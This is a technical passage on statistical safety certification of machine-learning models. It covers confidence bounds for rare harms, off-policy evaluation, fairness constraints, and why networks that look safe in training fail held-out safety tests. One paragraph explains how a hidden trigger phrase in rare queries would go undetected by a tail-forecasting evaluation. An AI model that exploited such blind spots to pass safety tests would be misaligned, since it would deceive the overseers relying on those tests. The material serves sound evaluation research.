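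The t formula can be computed for unbounded scores, but the resulting bound can be wrong far more often than δ allows. Suppose a cost model gives almost every answer a score of 0, but gives one answer in 2,000 a score of 1,000. The true mean is 0.5, and the user's limit is 0.1. A sample of 1,000 answers contains no high-scoring answer about 61% of the time. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t bound is also zero. The test therefore passes an unsafe model in at least 61% of runs, although δ is 5%. If the user knew that scores never exceed 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality would be valid, but its margin would be 38.7.

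This distribution has a heavy tail, so rare, very large values contribute much of the mean. The central limit theorem still applies eventually, but it can require far more data than the user has. Phan and colleagues show a skewed distribution for which the distribution of the sample mean is still visibly non-normal at 80 points, well beyond the common rule of thumb of 30. Importance weights, which correct for data logged under a different model, often cause the same problem even in much larger samples.

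One remedy is to cap the score, much as Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss in their language-model bounds. Any of the bounds then works, but capping a cost model's scores changes the constraint. With a cap of 10, an answer that scores 1,000 counts the same as one that scores 10. Another remedy is to limit the share of answers whose score exceeds a threshold. Each answer then counts as 0 or 1, which allows the exact binomial bound, but the constraint ignores how far the worst answers exceed the threshold. Either way, the user should decide whether the new constraint still describes the harm that matters.

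### Small samples

Phan and colleagues developed their bound for graded scores and small samples. It builds on a bound by the statistician T. W. Anderson from 1969, and the idea is to account for every population that could plausibly have produced the sample. For each observed score, some unknown share of the population lies at or below it. If the scores have a continuous distribution, these shares behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The computation runs as follows:

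1. Draw as many uniform random numbers as there are scores, and sort them. They stand in for the unknown shares.
2. Find the highest population mean that these shares allow, over all samples that rank no higher than the observed one on a chosen scale.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the 95th percentile of the results as the upper bound.

The bound is proven to hold for every sample size and every distribution with a known upper limit. One version is never looser than Anderson's bound or Hoeffding's inequality at the usual confidence levels. In simulations with three distributions on the range from 0 to 1, the new bounds were also tighter than Maurer and Pontil's. The t bound was wrong in more than 5% of small samples for two of the three distributions. When scores are 0 or 1 and the method ranks samples by their mean, it gives the exact binomial bound, so it cannot improve on 9.6% in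 the running example. The method is most useful when experts give graded ratings to a few dozen answers.

Language-model evaluations often use small samples because expert questions and labels are expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested whether the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), are reliable for such samples. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, drawing the true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the CLT-based 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller evaluations. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has zero width even though the true rate is still uncertain. They consider CLT-based intervals adequate for evaluations with thousands of questions.

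Safety testing is often harder than these simulations suggest, because the 92.5% is an average over all success rates, while harmful answers are usually rare and the normal approximation is worst near zero. If a model's true violation rate is 2%, a sample of 100 points contains no violations about 13% of the time. The t bound is then zero, so the probability of error is 13% instead of 5%. Even 1,000 points are too few if the true rate is 0.1%, because 37% of such samples contain no violations. The reliability of the bound therefore depends more on the expected number of violations than on the number of points.

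Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, an improved normal approximation, or a simple Bayesian interval. They advise against the exact binomial interval because it is wider than it needs to be on average. This is sensible advice for reporting benchmark scores, but a Seldonian guarantee has to hold at every true violation rate. With no violations in 100 points, Wilson's one-sided 95% bound is 2.6%. A model with a true rate just above 2.6% produces such a sample about 7% of the time, which exceeds the permitted 5%. The exact bound is 3.0%, which keeps the error rate within 5%.

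All these calculations also assume that the data points are independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that normal intervals fail when questions come in clusters, such as several questions about the same passage. Correcting for clustering did not fully fix the intervals in small samples. A safety test can have the same problem if it draws ten answers to each of 100 prompts. In the extreme case, the ten answers to each prompt are either all harmful or all harmless. The sample then contains 100 independent results rather than 1,000, and 80 violations come from just 8 prompts. The exact bound rises from 9.6% to about 14%.

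### How much data does a rare harm require?

The best possible result for a rare harm is a sample with no violations. If the true rate is p, the probability of such a sample is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives the exact binomial bound:

U = 1 − δ^(1/m) ≈ ln(1/δ) / m

For δ = 0.05 this is about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. To certify a rate below 1 in 1,000, a user needs about 3,000 points without a single violation. The other bounds require more:

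| Limit on the violation rate | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,600 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8.6 million | 1.5 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality does so badly because its margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so a limit 1,000 times stricter requires a million times as much data. The table has no column for the t bound because that bound is zero for any sample without violations, even a sample of two.

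Raising the confidence level takes much less additional data than tightening the limit. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence increases the exact requirement for a 1-in-1,000 limit from about 3,000 points to 6,900, while tightening the limit by a factor of ten always takes about ten times as much data.

The figure of 3,000 also assumes that the sample contains no violations. If it contains one, the requirement rises to about 4,740 points. A model therefore has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. Even with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, a sample of 3,000 points will contain at least one violation about a quarter of the time.

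Without further assumptions, a better inequality could not reduce the 3,000 points needed. Suppose a method certified a rate below 1 in 1,000 after 2,000 points without a violation. A model with a true rate just above 1 in 1,000 produces such a sample about 13.5% of the time, so the method would wrongly certify it too often. The exact bound is the best that any valid method can do with a sample without violations. Betting can match it, but only if the gambler stakes almost everything on every point, and a single violation then wipes out nearly all the wealth.

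Samples this large are expensive if experts have to label them. Bowyer and colleagues cite a collection of 510 contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. At that price per document, 3,000 labels would cost nearly $12 million. Even a certified rate of 1 in a million may not be low enough for a widely used model, because it allows up to 1,000 harmful answers a day if the model receives a billion daily queries.

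### Can rare behaviour be extrapolated?

Sampling only one answer per query discards information. A language model's output is usually random, so a query that produced a harmless answer once may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability and use it to predict failures that a small evaluation would not show.

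Their method concentrates on the riskiest queries. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, describes how the highest values in a sample tend to behave. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is approximately a straight line when ψ is large:

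log(share of queries above ψ) ≈ Aψ + B

The researchers fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To predict the riskiest of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to where the share is 1 in 100,000 and convert the score there back into a probability.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. From evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main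 method.

These results are useful for finding dangers early, but a 34% rate of underestimates is far above a 5% failure probability. More importantly, the method does not control that rate, which depends on whether the tail continues in a straight line beyond the data and whether the deployed model receives the same kinds of queries as the evaluation. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast from ten scores is sensitive to chance, and that the evaluation may be too small to reveal the extreme tail.

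The method would fail to detect a hidden trigger. Suppose that one query in 10,000 contains a phrase that always produces harmful instructions, while every other query is almost perfectly safe. An evaluation with 1,000 queries misses the phrase about 90% of the time, and the ten highest scores then contain no trace of it. The rule of three requires 3,000 clean points because it allows for hidden failures of this kind. A forecast of low risk therefore cannot replace the safety test, although a forecast of high risk is a good reason to withhold a model.

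### Constraints built from several quantities

So far, g has been one average minus a limit. Many fairness constraints combine several averages. The "80% rule" in US employment practice, for example, compares the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision. If the rates are r₁ and r₂, the constraint is

g = 0.8 − min( r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁ ) ≤ 0

No single measurement on one person has this g as its average, so the bounds above do not apply directly. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, solves the problem in three steps. The user types the constraint as a formula, and a program turns it into an expression tree. The leaves of the tree are averages and constants, and each branching point is an operation such as subtraction or division. The program next computes a confidence interval for each average. With k averages, the union bound gives each interval a failure probability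 of δ/k. Finally, the program works from the leaves to the top of the tree with interval arithmetic, which finds the lowest and highest results that the intervals allow:

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] / [c, d] = from the smallest to the largest of a/c, a/d, b/c and b/d

If the interval [c, d] contains zero, the quotient could take any value, and the algorithm returns NSF. The upper end of the interval at the top of the tree is the bound on g. The UMass tutorial *Advanced Topics* works through the same procedure for the difference between two groups' prediction errors.

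A small group in the safety data limits what the test can show, because the test estimates each group's rate from that group's records alone. For example, a model might approve loans for exactly half of 800 men and half of 200 women. With δ = 0.05, each group gets a 97.5% t interval, which runs from 46.0% to 54.0% for men and from 42.0% to 58.0% for women. The lowest ratio these intervals allow is 42.0/54.0, or 0.78, so the upper bound on g is about 0.02. The algorithm therefore returns NSF and rejects the model, even though the observed rates are identical. If the same number of records were split evenly between men and women, both intervals would run from 45.0% to 55.0%, the lowest ratio would be 0.82, and the model would pass.

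Rare outcomes make ratios even harder to bound. If two equally large groups have the same observed rate, the test requires about 410 people in each group when that rate is 50%, about 7,700 when it is 5%, and about 40,000 when it is 1%. Harmful answers are usually rare, so testing a limit on the ratio of their rates between groups usually requires the larger samples.

Dividing δ loosens the bound only slightly. With four averages instead of one, each Hoeffding interval is about 17% wider. Interval arithmetic can loosen the bound much more, because it combines the least favourable values of all the averages. In an extreme example from Giguere, the average of a score plus the average of its negative is always zero, but interval arithmetic returns an interval twice as wide as the one for either average. In the loan example, the groups are independent, so the men's rate is unlikely to be at the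 top of its interval while the women's is at the bottom.

Rewriting the constraint can avoid much of this loss. As long as both rates are positive, the 80% rule is equivalent to two inequalities without division:

0.8r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0 and 0.8r₂ − r₁ ≤ 0

Each left-hand side is a weighted difference between two independent averages, so a t bound applies to it directly. With the 800 men and 200 women, the upper bounds are about −0.04 and −0.05, so the model passes on the same data that led to NSF before. Each test can use the full δ of 0.05, because a model that breaks the 80% rule breaks one of the two inequalities and would have to pass that inequality's test to be returned. At a rate of 5%, this version requires about 2,100 people per group instead of 7,700. It is less flexible than an expression tree, because someone has to find a suitable rewriting for each constraint.

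Giguere tested the expression-tree bounds on data about 5,278 people convicted of crimes, using a model that predicted reoffending. He treated these people as the whole population, so he knew the true value of g, and drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 records for each of five definitions of fairness. In every experiment, at least 95% of the bounds were above the true value. The t intervals gave tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality, but both were loose for equalized odds, which adds two absolute differences between error rates and so combines four averages.

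Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* shows the effect of this looseness. It applies a stricter ratio limit of 0.9 to a credit data set with 1,000 records, 600 of them for the safety test. In 50 trials at each sample size, the constrained algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit, while ordinary logistic regression and Fairlearn, a standard fairness library, often did. But even with all 1,000 records and a model with about 60 input features and no hidden layers, the constrained algorithm returned NSF in some trials.

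## What if the network must be judged from logged data?

Every bound so far requires scoring the candidate model's own behaviour, and collecting those scores can be dangerous. A hospital can't try a new dosing rule on patients just to find out whether it is safe. But it does have records from an older rule, which show the patients' conditions, the doses and the results.

In reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to make sequences of decisions, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns probability π(a|s) to action a in situation s, and a neural network can compute these probabilities. Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform.

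### Importance sampling

Suppose a record h contains T situations and actions and ends with a score X, which is 1 if the patient came to harm and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling multiplies the score by a weight, the product of one ratio per step:

w = π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × … × π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)

The probability of a record depends on the policy's choices and on how the patient's body reacts to them. The reactions have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel, and w equals Pr_new(h)/Pr_old(h). The average of wX over the old policy's records is therefore

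Σ Pr_old(h) × w(h) × X(h) = Σ Pr_new(h) × X(h)

The right-hand side is the new policy's average harm, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, although a single sample can be far off.

For example, suppose the old policy gives a low or a high dose with equal probability, and the new one gives the low dose 80% of the time. The low dose harms 2% of patients and the high dose harms 10%. Low-dose records get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and high-dose records get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% = 3.6%, which is exactly the new policy's harm rate.

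The calculation fails if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took. The log contains no records of that action, so any harm it causes counts as zero and the estimate of harm is too low.

### High-confidence evaluation and improvement

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned this estimate into a lower confidence bound on a policy's average reward, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The wide range of the weighted scores makes a useful bound hard to get. One of the paper's tests was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over 20 steps, a weighted score could in principle exceed a billion, though the largest in 100,000 records was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to the range, gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, and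 the empirical Bernstein bound gave about −130,000.

Their remedy is to clip every weighted score at a threshold c, which reduces the range of the scores to c. Clipping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the clipped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. They used a twentieth of the records to choose c and computed an empirical Bernstein bound from the rest. The bound was 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191.

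Clipping makes estimates of harm too low, so the policy looks safer than it is. The user can avoid this by scoring harmless records 1 and harmful ones 0, computing a lower bound on the harmless share, and subtracting it from 1 to get an upper bound on the harmful share. Actions missing from the log then count as harmful. However, the weights of all the harmless records now add noise to the estimate, whereas before only those of the harmful records did.

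Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh built a full learning algorithm around the bound in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The algorithm already had the main parts of the standard Seldonian algorithm, with a fifth of the records set aside for candidate selection. Its guarantee is exact with the clipped bound, but only approximate with a t bound or a bootstrap, which resamples the records many times to estimate how much their mean varies. On mountain car, the exact version could improve the policy with 900 records, while an incremental version with the bootstrap needed as few as 50.

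In these experiments, the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the 5% allowed. The t bound is too cautious here because it is a lower bound on reward, and a sample usually misses the largest weights and so underestimates the mean. An upper bound on harm would be too low for the same reason, as in the earlier example of a cost model with rare, very high scores.

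Even the clipped bound needs a lot of data when rewards are rare. In a simulation based on a large company's website, a policy chose 20 advertisements in a row for each visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million records to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better.

### Why long sequences carry so little information

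The noise in the estimate depends on the average squared weight, or second moment. For a single step this is

Σ π_new(a|s)² / π_old(a|s) = 1 + χ²

where the sum runs over the actions and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far apart the two policies are. If the divergence is the same in every situation, each step multiplies the second moment by the same factor:

average of w² = (1 + χ²)^T

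A divergence of 0.05 is modest. For example, if the old policy takes two actions equally often, the new policy takes one of them 61% of the time. The second moment is then 2.7 after 20 steps, 132 after 100, and about 17,000 after 200. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of records by the second moment gives the number of unweighted records that would be equally informative. At 200 steps, 17,000 logged records are therefore roughly as informative as one unweighted record, and matching the 1,000 safety points of the running example would take about 17 million logged records.

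This happens because the old policy rarely produces records like the new policy's. Over 200 decisions, the new policy takes its favoured action about 122 times on average, but only about 0.1% of the old policy's records contain that action at least that many times. The median weight is about 0.006, so the mean weight of 1 depends on a few very large values that most samples don't include.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the number of steps. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon.

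### Why deep policies are worse placed

These formulas depend on how many action probabilities training changes and by how much, not on the number of parameters. A policy stored as a table can change in a few situations without changing in the rest. If only 5 of the 200 steps differ, each with a divergence of 0.05, the second moment is 1.28. A network uses the same parameters in every situation, so a gradient step that improves one decision usually shifts many others slightly. Small shifts at all 200 steps produce the factor of 17,000.

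Fine-tuning often includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original network. The penalty keeps the average change small but does not limit the weight of any single record.

The weights also require the old policy's probabilities. These are exact if the old policy was a network that logged them, but someone has to estimate them if it was a group of doctors or a commercial language model that returns only text. The estimation errors multiply across steps, so overestimating each ratio by 1% inflates a 200-step weight by a factor of 7.3. Unless the user can bound these errors, the guarantee depends on the assumption that the estimated probabilities are right.

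### What do the remedies do to the guarantee?

Clipping preserves the guarantee but can make the test impossible to pass. In the 200-step example, clipping weights at 100 lowers the mean weight from 1 to about 0.56. Even with unlimited data and a policy that never causes harm, the test could not certify a violation rate below 44%. A higher threshold solves this but makes the estimate noisy again. With a well-chosen threshold, a harmless policy would need about 7 million logged records to pass a 10% limit, compared with about 90 fresh records using the empirical Bernstein bound.

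Per-step estimators multiply each step's reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it. They remain unbiased, so a suitable bound still gives a guarantee. They don't help if the score comes only at the end, as it does when someone judges a complete answer. A related method replaces the product with a ratio of how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action. Liu and colleagues show that in favourable cases, with either method, the variance grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. But they also give a two-step example in which the variance rises from 0.23 with ordinary weights to 0.27 with per-step weights and 0.32 with the visit ratio. Their analysis assumes the visit ratio is known, but in practice the user has to estimate it, which makes the guarantee approximate.

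A learned model of the environment avoids importance weights, because the new policy can run inside it. However, the model's errors carry over into the estimate, and a longer simulation doesn't correct them. Doubly robust estimators add a correction by applying importance weights to the differences between the model's predictions and the logged outcomes. If the old policy's action probabilities are known exactly and the model is trained on separate data, the estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. But the differences can be negative, so clipping them can also err on the unsafe side. The correction can also fail on long sequences. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, prove that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction almost vanishes and the model's error remains. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) and *PERRY* (2025) compute confidence intervals using learned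 models or synthetic data. The bootstrap intervals need less data but are approximate.

Staying close to the old policy reduces the noise at its source and leaves the guarantee intact. Thomas and colleagues do this by mixing the two policies:

π_mix = α × π_new + (1 − α) × π_old

Mixing the new policy into the logging policy with weight α multiplies the chi-squared divergence at each step by α². An even mixture cuts the divergence from 0.05 to 0.0125 per step, which reduces the second moment of the importance weights over 200 steps from 17,000 to 12. The certificate covers only the mixture, which may gain much less than the new policy would.

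The user can then deploy the mixture, log new records and take another step, but each round adds a chance of error. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the paper's bound on the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 0.05, that probability can reach 50% after ten rounds unless the user divides δ among the rounds.

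*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to choose how far a new policy may move from a known safe one. The method caps the ratio of the new policy's probability to the safe policy's. It starts from the most cautious cap and uses the safe policy's records to find the loosest acceptable one. The paper's theorem limits the expected loss, up to a term that depends on how much the chosen cap changes when one record changes. This is weaker than a Seldonian guarantee, because the average loss over all runs can be acceptable even if many runs return an unsafe policy. The exact weights also take too much computation, so the experiments, including one with a small language model, use approximations.

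### When can a language model avoid the problem?

A language model is also a policy, with tokens as its actions. For a 500-token answer and a divergence of 0.05 per token, the second moment is about 39 billion, so old answers are useless for certifying a new model this way. Usually the developer can instead run the new model on held-out prompts and have people judge the answers, without showing them to any user. Each answer is then one data point with a weight of 1, whatever its length, and the ordinary held-out bounds apply.

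This works if the harm is visible in the answer itself, as with instructions for making a weapon, but every new model needs a fresh set of judgments. Xiang and colleagues try to avoid this by reusing human judgments of an older model's answers. They represent all the answers as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and give more weight to old answers that resemble the new model's. They then use the weighted judgments to correct the scores of automated judges. In tests that estimated how often people would prefer a model's answers to its rivals', the average error was between 1 and 10 percentage points, compared with 26 to 41 points for importance sampling with estimated ratios. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the judges' errors vary smoothly with meaning, but they give no bound at a chosen δ for a finite sample, so the method can't replace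 a safety test.

Testing a model on newly generated answers is not enough when the harm happens to the user afterwards, such as when someone follows bad medical advice or becomes more distressed over weeks of conversation. Usage logs record some of these outcomes, but users choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates it highly. Comparing models by their ratings therefore partly measures differences between their readers.

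They prove that a randomised experiment, in which chance decides which model each user gets, and fresh answers to stored prompts are together enough to recover a model's average effect. The logs can reduce the noise but can't replace the experiment. This seriously limits certification before release, because the theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, so some users would have to receive the new model before it had passed the test.

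The result also assumes a single exchange. In a longer conversation, each user message depends on the model's previous answer and on things about the user that the log doesn't contain, so replaying the stored messages to a new model doesn't show how the conversation would have gone. A developer could simulate the user with another model, but the certificate would cover only the simulated users.

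## Why do networks that look safe in training fail the safety test?

Networks that look safe in training often fail the safety test because candidate selection predicts the test result from the same data used to train them. A large network can fit those data so closely that the prediction is unreliable. When a network fails the test, the algorithm returns NSF, even if a safe and useful network exists. Training under a constraint is also hard, so candidate selection may never find that network.

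### The best of many noisy estimates

Candidate selection compares many models and prefers those that look safe on the candidate data, including some that look safe only because of a lucky sample. This selection bias makes the chosen model's observed violation rate too low on average, even though the observed rate for any one fixed model is right on average. If k models are equally unsafe, the lowest of their observed rates is on average up to about √(2 ln k) standard errors below the true rate.

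Suppose the limit is again 10%, there are 1,000 candidate points and 1,000 safety points, and every model has a true violation rate just above 10%. The table treats the models' sampling errors as independent.

| Models compared | Lowest observed rate, on average | Chance that at least one seems likely to pass | The same chance with a doubled interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 47% | 1.3% |
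| 100 | 7.7% | 99.8% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | Almost 100% | 72% |

With 100 models, candidate selection almost always finds one that is predicted to pass. The t test uses new data, however, so it passes this model in only about 6% of runs, and the algorithm returns NSF in the rest.

Training a network involves many such comparisons. The Seldonian Toolkit's facial recognition example trains a network with 147,682 parameters to classify faces as male or female. One run takes 2,000 gradient steps, and candidate selection keeps the one with the lowest loss among those predicted to pass. Neighbouring steps produce similar networks, so they amount to far fewer than 2,000 independent attempts. But gradient descent changes the parameters to improve results on the candidate data, which can create more bias than picking the best of 2,000 random networks. A comment in the example's code warns of overfitting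 beyond 1,200 steps.

A separate validation set only partly solves the problem if researchers use it repeatedly. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned several competing fairness methods until each met the limit on validation data, but four of them still often exceeded it on test data.

### Inflation

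Even without selection bias, candidate selection needs a margin. If a model's predicted bound is exactly zero and the prediction is accurate, chance gives it a bound above zero on the safety data about half the time. The doubled interval in the UMass tutorial provides such a margin by requiring

μ̂ + 2 × (σ̂ / √m) × t ≤ 0

where μ̂ and σ̂ come from the candidate data and m is the number of safety points. If μ̂ were exactly right, a model that just met this condition would pass about 95% of the time for δ = 0.05. But μ̂ has its own sampling error, which depends on the number of candidate points, and the formula doesn't include that number. With equally large candidate and safety sets, the chance of passing is roughly 88%. With 20% of the data for candidate selection and 80% for the test, it is about 77%, and getting back to 95% would take a factor of about 3.2 instead of 2. These figures still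 assume no selection bias.

RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for decisions such as loan approvals, applies the doubling to each average in the constraint before combining them. It also adjusts for the size of the safety set. If the safety set is 1.5 times as large as the candidate set, 200 measurements from one group count as 300.

Luo and colleagues use a different rule in FRG, their algorithm for fair representations. A representation is a list of numbers that a network computes from a person's record, for other models to use as input. FRG's constraint limits the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, whatever model uses the representation. During candidate selection, FRG multiplies the whole upper bound U by a factor α of at least 1 and requires αU ≤ 0. Because αU ≤ 0 exactly when U ≤ 0, the factor doesn't make the requirement stricter, as inflation usually would. For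 example, doubling a bound of −0.001 gives −0.002, so a candidate that barely qualified still qualifies.

The paper's appendix nevertheless reports that α had a large effect. With a limit of 0.035 on the gap and δ = 0.01, FRG returned no models for α up to 1.5, but returned one in 90% of trials at 1.75 and in all trials from 2 upwards. From 2.25 upwards, the representations predicted no better than random guessing, with an AUC of 0.50. This may be because α changes the training. FRG adds λαU to the loss, where λ is a penalty weight that training adjusts, so a larger α pushes the network harder towards a low U. The software could also have applied α to only part of the bound, such as the width of the interval. Under the published formula, α sets the strength of the penalty and provides no safety margin. In another experiment, with δ = 0.1, changing α did not affect how often FRG returned a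 model.

FRG's predictions can also be optimistic when its adversary is out of date. The adversary is a second network that tries to infer a person's group from the representation, and FRG uses it to estimate the worst gap that any later model could produce. Training a new adversary after every step would take too long, so candidate selection updates the old one with one to ten gradient steps. If those updates don't keep up with changes in the representation, it looks fairer than it will in the safety test, which uses a separately trained adversary.

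Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, take into account that training sees only a small batch of data at each step. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, fine-tunes a language model under a limit on the average score from a cost model. Candidate selection adds K standard deviations to the mean cost, where

K = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_m / √m

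B is the number of points in a batch, m is the number of safety points, and t_B and t_m are the corresponding t quantiles. The term with m is the tutorial's doubled interval, and the term with B allows for noise in the batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose the weights 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance of safety and helpfulness in practice. No theorem justifies these weights, or the tutorial's factor of 2, as a correction for selection bias.

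### When inflation has no effect

A network that fits its training data perfectly defeats all of these rules. Suppose that the constraint limits the error rate to 10%, and the network classifies all 1,000 candidate points correctly. Every violation score is then 0, so the sample mean and standard deviation are both 0. For any inflation factor c, the predicted bound on the error rate is

0 + c × (0 / √1000) × t = 0

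Candidate selection therefore predicts that the network will pass by the widest possible margin. But if the network's true error rate is 12%, it will make about 120 errors on 1,000 safety points. The bound is then 13.7%, and the algorithm returns NSF. HC-RLHF's larger factor doesn't help, because it also multiplies a standard deviation of zero. FRG's α doesn't help either, because it only multiplies a bound that is already negative.

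Bounds that don't use the sample variance have the same problem. Doubling Hoeffding's margin gives a predicted bound of 7.7%, which is still below the limit, and doubling the exact binomial bound gives only 0.6%. All these formulas assume that the points used to judge the model didn't influence it, but this network has memorised them. An inflation factor large enough to make Hoeffding's bound reject this network would also reject every other network, because none can have fewer observed errors than this one's zero.

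The example applies to constraints on errors, including limits on the difference between two groups' error rates, because a network with no training errors has a difference of zero. It doesn't apply in the same way to a limit on how often each group receives a favourable prediction. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the candidate data have favourable labels, a network that memorises the labels reproduces the 20-point gap, which can be measured during candidate selection.

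### Finding a safe network

Even if the result of the safety test can be predicted accurately, training still has to find a network that would pass. For small models, UMass' *Candidate Selection* tutorial uses a black-box optimiser, which tries different parameter settings and compares their scores. It adds a barrier function to the objective to steer the search away from settings that are predicted to fail. Black-box search is impractical for networks with thousands or billions of parameters, so training them usually requires gradients.

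The usual approach is to search for a saddle point of the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ × U(θ)

Here f is the loss, U is the predicted upper bound on g, and λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that changes during training. Each step moves θ to reduce L and moves λ to increase it, so λ rises while U is above zero and falls while U is below zero, but never goes below zero itself. Because λ adjusts during training, there is no need to choose a fixed penalty in advance. FRG and HC-RLHF both use this approach.

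For convex problems, in which the loss surface has no separate valleys, the right λ makes the best penalised model also the best constrained model, under mild conditions. Neural networks are not convex, and the best safe model may not minimise the penalised loss for any value of λ. Consider three models under a violation limit of 10%:

| Model | Loss f | Violation rate | g | f + 20g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
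| A | 1.0 | 15% | +0.05 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 5% | −0.05 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.5 | 9% | −0.01 | 2.3 |

Model C is the best safe choice, because it meets the limit with a lower loss than B. But A has the lowest penalised loss when λ is below 20, and B has the lowest when λ is above 20. If training finds the minimum each time, λ rises when training selects A and falls when it selects B, so training alternates between the two and never selects C. The duality gap is the difference between C's loss of 2.5 and the penalised problem's optimum of 2.0.

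Real networks change gradually, so they may pass through models like C. They can still oscillate, because λ keeps rising until the network meets the limit, and by then the penalty may be too strong. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.optimizers.gradient_descent.gradient_descent_adam* documentation, the software returns the step with the lowest loss among those that meet the constraints, rather than the last step. A run can oscillate and still produce a good candidate, but choosing among many steps adds selection bias.

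Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, separate the statistical problem from the optimisation problem. They prove that a class of models is learnable under constraints if and only if it is learnable without them. If the class has VC dimension d, the number of examples needed for each constraint is at most a constant times

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the best model meeting the constraints on the training data has a nearly optimal loss and exceeds each limit on an average by at most ε. The constraints therefore don't fundamentally increase the amount of data needed for learning. For networks, though, the formula can require an enormous number of examples. The smallest upper limit on the VC dimension that Dziugaite and Roy listed is 26 million. With that value and ε = 0.05, the formula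 gives about 10 billion examples times the constant. The theorem also allows a violation of up to ε, so a user who needs g ≤ 0 has to train with a stricter limit.

Even with enough data, the theorem applies only if someone can solve the constrained problem. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that it may be hard to find any network parameters that meet the constraints, and that alternating updates of θ and λ have no general guarantee. They prove that solving the dual problem, which means choosing λ to maximise the lowest penalised loss, gives an approximate solution. The approximation adds error to the loss but not to the constraints, and this error depends on how flexible the network is and how strict the constraints are.

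*Everywhere Learning* (2026) bounds the duality gap for networks in a related setting, where the constraints apply to individual data points. The bound shrinks as the network better approximates a richer class of functions, which sufficiently wide networks can do. It grows with the size of the multipliers, so strict constraints can still leave a wide gap. A larger network may therefore be easier to train under constraints, but it can also memorise more of the candidate data.

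### Separate data for the constraint

The remedy for memorised data is to evaluate the constraint on data the network was not trained on. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) does this by treating training as a game between two players. One player adjusts θ to reduce the penalised loss on a training set, and the other adjusts the multipliers according to the constraint violations on a separate validation set. In a Seldonian algorithm, both sets would come from the candidate data, and the safety data would remain untouched.

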